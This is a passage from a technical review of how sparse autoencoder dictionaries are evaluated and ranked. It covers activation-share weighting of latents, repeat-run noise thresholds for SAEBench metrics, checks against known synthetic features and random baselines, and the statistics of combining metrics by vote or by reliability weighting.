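Before a lab combines metrics, it has usually already combined thousands of latents within each metric. SAEBench averages its interpretability score equally over 1,000 latents and samples only latents that are not dead, so dead latents don't lower the score. CE-Bench takes a maximum, so one latent determines each component score for a story pair. Gulko and colleagues tried two alternatives to the maximum on the same 48 SAEs. Agreement with SAEBench fell from 77.30% of pairs to 70.92% when they averaged over latents, and to 56.29% when they counted latents with unusual scores. They also describe the RouteSAE evaluation, which averages a grade from 1 to 5 over the most strongly activated latents.

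Zhang and Wang argue that an equal average is already a choice of weights, and a poor one, because latents contribute so unequally. They measure a latent's contribution by its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i = \text{average over tokens of } \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}$$

They call this share dominance, though it has nothing to do with Pareto dominance. In the median SAE they tested, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on a typical input. In some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. Zhang and Wang propose weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its share:

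$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i s_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents. Ten of them score 0.60 and supply 30% of the activation, and the other 990 score 0.80. The average score is 0.798 if every latent counts equally and 0.74 if latents are weighted by activation. A second dictionary whose latents all score 0.77 would rank below the first under equal weighting and above it under activation weighting.

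To see whether this happens in practice, Zhang and Wang sorted each SAE's latents into four groups by activation share and tested 20 from each. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent, then used it to rank three passages by how strongly they activate that latent. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. Across all SAEs, the latents with the highest shares scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The high-share latents did worse in 65.2% of SAEs.

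That difference is small on average but varies enough between architectures to change their ranking. The table compares the equally weighted average of the four groups, calculated from Zhang and Wang's results, with the score of the high-share group alone.

| Architecture | Equal average of all groups | High-share group only |
|---|---|---|
| P-anneal | 69.5% (1st) | 67.1% (1st) |
| BatchTopK | 65.9% (2nd) | 61.5% (3rd) |
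| Matryoshka | 64.6% (3rd) | 61.6% (2nd) |
| TopK | 63.1% (4th) | 59.2% (6th) |
| ReLU | 61.3% (5th) | 60.5% (5th) |
| Gated | 59.5% (6th) | 60.8% (4th) |
| JumpReLU | 57.9% (7th) | 58.7% (7th) |

TopK and Gated change places, and the gap between second and sixth place shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.4. Only four of the ten individual SAEs with the best overall accuracy were also among the ten most accurate on high-share latents.

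This table can't show which recipe is better because the architectures don't have matched L0. Gated SAEs had a median L0 of 1,383, and BatchTopK SAEs had 49. Zhang and Wang suspect that Gated and JumpReLU SAEs show no clear deficit among high-share latents because their L0 is high. With that many latents active, no latent has much of a share. The deficit did appear for JumpReLU on artificial data in which they controlled sparsity directly.

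The size of the deficit also depends on which language models write and judge the explanations. Zhang and Wang tested every pairing of two models as writer and judge on six SAEs. Every pairing showed a deficit, with averages ranging from 3.3 to 18.8 percentage points. Allowing longer explanations made little difference.

The effect of weighting by activation share also depends on the type of test. On two SAEs, high-share latents did about 10 points worse at ordering passages, but the groups scored almost the same on a simpler test of whether each token activated the latent. So weighting would hardly have changed the result of the simpler test. SAEBench's judge also answers a yes-or-no question, so its interpretability score might not change much either.

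Whether activation share is the right weight depends on the use. A researcher tracing how a language model reached an answer will mostly encounter latents with a high activation share, so their quality matters most. A lab searching for rare signs of deception or dangerous knowledge cares about latents that are usually off, which would get almost no weight. They might not be tested at all, because Zhang and Wang left out latents that activated on fewer than 80 passages. Karvonen and colleagues objected to a total score because users want different things, and the same objection applies to weighting latents within a dictionary.

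Redundancy also has to be averaged, over pairs of latents. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. In the median SAE, high-share latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In a TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M, for example, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They rarely activate together, yet their directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had much the same effect on its predictions. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. It doesn't raise L0 or the reconstruction error, and it leaves fewer latents dead, so a dictionary can score well on the usual metrics even when several of its latents are redundant.

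### Which SAEBench metrics overlap

Zhang and Wang also tested how SAEBench's metrics relate to their criteria, using 246 of the suite's SAEs. They used loss recovered to represent completeness, the automated interpretability score for monosemanticity, and their own redundancy measure for the remaining criterion. To test a pair of criteria, they ranked the SAEs on each one, separately for each language model and width, and multiplied the two ranks, so the product is high only if both ranks are high. They then correlated this product with each of the other six metrics.

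| SAEBench metric | Criteria | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | completeness | 0.97 |
| TPP | completeness | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | monosemanticity | 0.49 |
| SCR | completeness and monosemanticity | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing | completeness and monosemanticity | 0.26 |
| Feature absorption | non-redundancy and monosemanticity | 0.25 |

Zhang and Wang had expected RAVEL and TPP to reflect non-redundancy and monosemanticity. They explain the result by arguing that an SAE can't edit a concept it has failed to capture, so fidelity limits both scores. Unlearning, however, correlated negatively with completeness (−0.56), as did loss recovered with interpretability (−0.66, and −0.88 for the narrowest dictionaries).

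If RAVEL duplicates loss recovered, a vote with one ballot per metric counts fidelity at least twice, and nearly three times with TPP. But the SAEs within each group also differ in L0, and both RAVEL and loss recovered rise with L0, which alone would produce a high correlation. At matched L0 the two metrics can rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka, for example, comes fifth on loss recovered and first on RAVEL. A lab using the metrics to choose an L0 should therefore treat them as near-duplicates, while a lab comparing recipes at the same L0 has reason to keep both.

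The weak correlations in the lower half of the table are less useful for building an index. A correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the differences in absorption unexplained, so the five criteria can't replace that metric.

### An index used during training

Testing explanations is too slow to repeat throughout training, so developers often track the share of dead latents, L0 and mean squared error instead. Zhang and Wang combined these three measurements into one ranking of SAE configurations and compared it with their own explanation test. They know of no earlier quantitative check of this shortcut. The ranking's Spearman correlation was 0.71 with the test scores of high-share latents, but only 0.36 with the scores of all latents.

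Part of this agreement may come from comparing SAEs trained on different language models. Average squared error ranged from 0.00034 for SAEs trained on OPT-125M to 146 for SAEBench's SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. This gap is due more to the language models than to the quality of the dictionaries, and Zhang and Wang advise against comparing SAE families like these directly.

The combined ranking and the explanation test had a correlation of 0.71 but shared only one or two of their top ten configurations. The correlation between CE-Bench's best formula and SAEBench's interpretability scores is also 0.71. An index that agrees this well with a reference can help a lab discard poor dictionaries, but the lab should still run the slower test on the remaining ones before choosing the best.

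## Tests of the metrics by repeated measurement and known features

The slower tests also have errors. A score can change when the same test is rerun on the same dictionary, and a stable score may still have little to do with the dictionary's quality. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, checked the suite for both problems in an audit published in May 2026. He covered sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, along with sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out feature absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

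### Scoring the same dictionary five times

Chanin ran each test five times on a dictionary of about 65,000 latents that Google had trained on Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the random seed, which determines things like which latents or passages a test samples, so any difference between the five scores is noise in the test.

If a score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two dictionaries' scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so he uses a margin of 2.78 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest difference that one run per dictionary can establish with 95% confidence is then

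$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
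| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest difference that TPP can reliably detect is larger than its average score. Sparse probing is nine times as noisy as sae-probes. Increasing the number of datasets from five to 113 would reduce sampling noise about fivefold, and the rest of the improvement probably comes from sae-probes training its classifiers more carefully.

A lab can reduce the noise by repeating the test. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per dictionary lowers the threshold from 3.93 to about 2.3 standard deviations. His paper gives 1.6, which would be right only if the noise level were known exactly.

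The RAVEL score varies less between repeated measurements than its two components, cause and isolation, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the measured value is 0.001. The errors must almost cancel, presumably because copying more latents from Tokyo to Paris changes the country more often but also disturbs more of the other facts. The score is therefore reliable because its equal weights happen to balance this trade-off. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its standard deviation would be about four times as large.

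### Training longer and training again

Repeated scoring can't show whether a higher score means a better dictionary. As one check, Chanin scored four SAEs at checkpoints during training, because he reasons that a good metric should rise as an SAE trains. He trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 and 100 active latents, each on 1.5 billion tokens.

Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL all rose during training. SCR with 10 latents zeroed fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger rate is a drop of about 0.09 over the run, three times SCR's smallest reliable difference. With 50 or more latents zeroed, SCR and TPP fell on all four SAEs. TPP rose on all four with 10 latents zeroed and on three with 20, so Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training does not fit the results at those settings.

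The check assumes that training improves the dictionary. Training reduces reconstruction error, but the experiments with known features described earlier show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions, so a falling score could be correct. This is unlikely for SCR because the scores for similar qualities moved the other way.

Researchers mostly compare small variations on a recipe, which is harder. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differ only in how many nested widths each training step uses, from one to four. He trained each variant from three random seeds and scored nine checkpoints of each run. He divided the variance of each score into the shares due to differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

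Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 scores. Simulated noise reached that level less than once in a thousand tries. Three of the seven scores measure reconstruction error (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity). The others are the share of latents that ever activate, sae-probes with one latent and with five latents, and RAVEL.

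Even this short list may be too long, because the simulated noise was independent at every checkpoint and so didn't account for some training runs being better than others throughout. For RAVEL, seeds account for 26% of the variance and variants for 25%. Each variant's average comes from three seeds, so chance differences between seeds would by themselves put about a third of the seeds' share, or 9%, between variants. RAVEL's rankings of the four variants also had an average correlation of only 0.20 between seeds. SCR with 20 latents zeroed has 15% of its variance between variants, which counts as weak evidence in the audit, but its seeds account for 68%, and chance differences between seeds alone would be expected to put about 23% between variants.

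Nine of the 34 scores ranked a different variant first on each of the three seeds, including sparse probing with one latent and SCR and TPP with 10 latents zeroed. Someone who trained each variant once and used one of these scores would have picked a winner that changed on the next run. But nine is no more than chance would give, since about 13 scores would behave this way if the winners were drawn at random. Chanin makes a similar point and offers the count as an illustration. Another nine scores had the same winner on all three seeds, which is more informative because chance would give about two.

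### How far the metrics agree

Chanin's metrics agreed moderately well about the four SAEs from two architectures and hardly at all about the four Matryoshka variants. Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement among several judges, expresses this as a single figure from 0 to 1. For $m$ metrics that rank $n$ dictionaries, let $R_j$ be the sum of the ranks that dictionary $j$ receives and $\bar{R}$ the average of these sums. Then

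$$W = \frac{12 \sum_j (R_j - \bar{R})^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 if every metric gives the same ranking and 0 if every dictionary has the same rank sum. A dictionary's Borda count is a constant minus its rank sum, so W also measures the spread of the Borda counts relative to their spread under complete agreement. In the cyclic example with dictionaries A, B and C, all three rank sums are 6, so W is 0 and the Borda counts are tied.

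When there are no ties, W follows from the average Spearman correlation $\bar{\rho}$:

$$W = \frac{(m-1)\,\bar{\rho} + 1}{m}$$

| Dictionaries | Metrics | Average Spearman correlation | Kendall's W | W expected from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two architectures, two sparsity levels | 30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Four Matryoshka variants | 17 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The usual significance test multiplies W by $m(n-1)$ and compares the result with 7.81 when there are four dictionaries. The result is about 41 for the two architectures and 6.8 for the Matryoshka variants, so only the first is significant. The test also assumes that the metrics are independent, but both sets include the same metric at several settings, which inflates the result.

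Four dictionaries allow only a coarse comparison, because they can be ordered in just 24 ways. Two unrelated metrics would order them identically one time in 24, and swapping one neighboring pair lowers a correlation from 1 to 0.8. The figure of 0.08 also comes from a single training seed. Luck in training doesn't explain it, though, because all the metrics scored the same four dictionaries, and a dictionary that turned out well by luck should have scored well on every valid metric. Either the metrics were too noisy to separate these dictionaries or they were measuring different things.

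### Dictionaries with known features

*SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data with known features, so a metric can be compared with the truth. The data imitate several properties of language. About two-thirds of the 16,384 features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". In these trees, at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. Some features are much more frequent than others, and some tend to occur together.

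*SynthSAEBench* scores a dictionary against the known true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as closely as possible, then averages the similarity of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and penalizes both missed and false activations.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, using five architectures at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so none could represent every feature. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, then checked whether each ranked the SAEs as MCC or F1 did, counting agreement with either as a success. This test can't cover automated interpretability or RAVEL, because they need real text or a real language model.

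Sparse probing agreed fairly well with MCC, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87, when the concept was a single feature, or a combination of features, that the SAE had room to represent. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The results for SCR and TPP depend heavily on how many latents the test zeroes, and so do the results from the training runs:

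| Score | Latents zeroed | As training continues | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 10 | rises on all four SAEs | −0.03 |
| TPP | 100 | falls on all four | 0.46 |
| TPP | 500 | falls on all four | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | falls on both BatchTopK SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR | 100 | falls on all four | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 | falls on all four | −0.64 |

TPP rises with training where it is unrelated to the truth and falls with training where it tracks the truth. SCR with 10 latents tracks MCC about as well as sparse probing does, but it scored an oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle is an artificial SAE that Chanin built from the true features, with perfect MCC and F1. It may have scored poorly because SCR always zeroes ten latents. The oracle keeps the unwanted feature in one or two of them, so zeroing the others can only do damage.

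Chanin also criticizes SCR because its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, though, and sparse probing's correlation with MCC ranged from 1.00 to 0.00 across the same variations. He attributes the 0.00 to MCC rising and falling with L0. The oracle and the training runs are stronger evidence against SCR.

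### Random dictionaries as a baseline

A metric should at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by training SAEs with one part fixed at or kept near random values. One version fixed the decoder's directions, and another fixed the encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

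The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. With an L0 of 160, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE, and its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a BatchTopK SAE. On RAVEL it did as well or better. But its dictionary is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length unconstrained. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction (about 60% of the variance explained) and on RAVEL (0.57–0.62 for the frozen decoder, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE). On sparse probing, a BatchTopK SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained one.

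Some of these matches may only reflect noisy tests. Korznikov and colleagues report average sparse probing scores of 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for trained SAEs, a gap slightly smaller than Chanin's threshold of 0.035. Their interpretability test used 200 latents. Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.010 at that sample size, which puts the threshold for this test near 0.04.

Chanin ran a simpler check on a smaller Gemma Scope dictionary. In one control, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent switched on as before but added a different latent's direction. In another, he replaced all the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same.

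| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The decoder's directions make up the dictionary, but shuffling them doesn't change the probing or interpretability scores, because both tests use only the latents' activations. SCR detects the shuffling easily, although the audit advises against using it. Shuffling lowers TPP by 0.042, which is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of its repeated scores. An index built from interpretability and probing alone could therefore score a dictionary with the wrong directions as high as one with the right directions.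 CE-Bench's formula could do the same, since it uses only activations and was fitted to the interpretability score.

### Checks against annotated images

Image models can also be tested against known concepts, because people have already labeled large sets of pictures. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds with 312 labeled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labeled objects. They computed a matching score by searching, for each label, for up to three latents that together switch on for the right pictures. They also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. Their perturbation score measures whether the latents matched to "striped" switch on and those matched to "solid" switch off.

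They applied these two scores and three existing ones to trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One existing score, which measures whether similar images activate the same latent, was nearly the same for all three. Another, based on how well latents predict attributes, separated them on everyday scenes but not on birds. The third, which measures whether images that were neighbors before encoding remain neighbors, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Only the two new scores correctly distinguished the trained SAEs from the other two on both sets of images.

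None of the three scores that failed is in SAEBench, and Klotz and colleagues were testing their own proposals against the alternatives. They acknowledge that the first two scores were designed for single latents, so part of the failure may come from averaging them over a whole dictionary.

Their two successful scores still disagree. Across SAE types and sizes, the matching and perturbation scores were positively correlated on birds, but on everyday scenes the correlation was near zero for latents matched in groups and negative for latents matched singly. For most SAE types on those scenes, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Passing a sanity check shows that a metric responds to training, but two metrics that pass can still rank dictionaries differently.

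Klotz and colleagues also found that an untrained SAE's matching score rises with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. A lab using a geometric mean could similarly take its zero points from random dictionaries. With the figures in the last table, the interpretability scale would start at 0.694 and RAVEL's at 0.291. The lab would still have to choose which random dictionary to use. If it used Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder as the zero for sparse probing, their trained SAE would score zero.

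### What noise does to a vote

Because a vote ignores the size of the gaps between scores, a metric that is mostly noise counts as much as a reliable one. Suppose one metric puts two dictionaries in the right order 95% of the time, while two others are right half the time, by chance. A majority vote of the three is right only 72.5% of the time. With four uninformative metrics instead of two, this would fall to 67%.

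Combining metrics can also help. If three metrics are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with seven such metrics the figure is 87%. If they all err together, seven metrics are no better than one. The same holds for averages. When $m$ scores each have a standard deviation of $s$ and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of their average is

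$$s \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\,r}{m}}$$

Averaging eight scores with independent errors reduces the noise to 35% of $s$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the noise only falls to 62% of $s$, and adding more metrics cannot bring it below 55%. SAEBench's errors are probably not independent, since sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same collection of short biographies. Repeating one test with new seeds gives errors that are closer to independent.

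Both calculations also assume that there is one correct ranking and that every metric measures it imperfectly. The average correlation between metrics is 0.08 among similar dictionaries, which gives little support to this assumption. If the metrics measure different qualities, averaging them reduces noise, but the result is a mixture of those qualities whose meaning depends on the weights.

### Matryoshka without SCR and TPP

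Chanin recommends no longer using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka ranked first on both in SAEBench, so dropping them leaves it first on three of six metrics (sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL) instead of five of eight. One account of the results puts Matryoshka only near the top on sparse probing, which would leave it first on two.

| Weighting | First on three metrics | First on two (without sparse probing) |
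|---|---|---|
| One vote per metric | 50% | 33% |
| One vote per family | 37.5% | 25% |

Matryoshka's first places no longer guarantee it a majority under either weighting. A rival that beat it on loss recovered, interpretability and unlearning would tie with it. ReLU's last place is also less certain, because the number of metrics on which every other architecture beats it falls from five to three. The six remaining metrics are not all sound either. The audit did not cover absorption or unlearning, and the winner on sparse probing with one latent changed with every seed.

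This is stronger evidence against the vote than against Matryoshka. On *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1 except at low L0, despite its poor reconstruction. The result may depend on the features being arranged in trees, since nested dictionaries suit nested features. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, where the features were independent, Matryoshka was one of the three worst architectures.

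### Weighting metrics by reliability

Instead of dropping unreliable metrics, a lab could give them less weight. Chanin provides a natural basis for this, a signal-to-noise ratio that divides the spread of a metric's scores across the four SAEs by its random movement between checkpoints. If all the metrics measured the same quality with independent errors, and the lab first rescaled them so that the gaps between dictionaries were equally large, the best weights would be proportional to the square of this ratio. A more cautious lab might use the ratio itself. With five of the metrics, the weights would be:

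| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio | Weight by ratio | Weight by squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 | 54% | 83% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 | 16% | 7% |
| SCR, 2–20 latents zeroed | about 3.7 | 14% | 6% |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | 10% | 3% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 7% | 1% |

Reconstruction error would largely determine the ranking, and SCR would count for more than RAVEL or interpretability. Reconstruction is the easiest quality to measure precisely, but *SynthSAEBench* shows that it can be misleading. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstruct the data better than other types of SAE but learn the true features less well, because they exploit small accidental overlaps between feature directions. An index dominated by reconstruction error would favor them.

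Other precise scores have similar problems. TPP with 500 latents zeroed ranked the Matryoshka variants consistently across seeds, with an average correlation of 0.87, although its scores fall as SAEs train. The most reliable metric in the audit, sae-probes, gives a dictionary and its shuffled copy the same score. Weighting metrics by reliability favors repeatable ones, whether or not they measure what the lab cares about.

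A safer use of the noise figures is to treat two dictionaries as tied on a metric whenever the gap between them is below the smallest reliable difference. In the invented example, C led A by 0.005 on sparse probing, far below the smallest reliable difference of 0.035. If that lead becomes a tie and the other gaps are real, A still beats B by two metrics to one and B still beats C, but A and C now tie overall. This removes the cycle and leaves A as the only dictionary that no other beats. The Borda count becomes 3.5 for A, 3 for B and 2.5 for C.

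Treating scores that are too close to separate as ties can make a metric's ranking inconsistent. Three dictionaries that score 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76 on sparse probing would tie in neighboring pairs, but the third would beat the first. Arrow's framework and the Borda count both require a consistent ranking from each metric. Pairwise majority can handle this by leaving out a metric's vote on any pair it can't separate.
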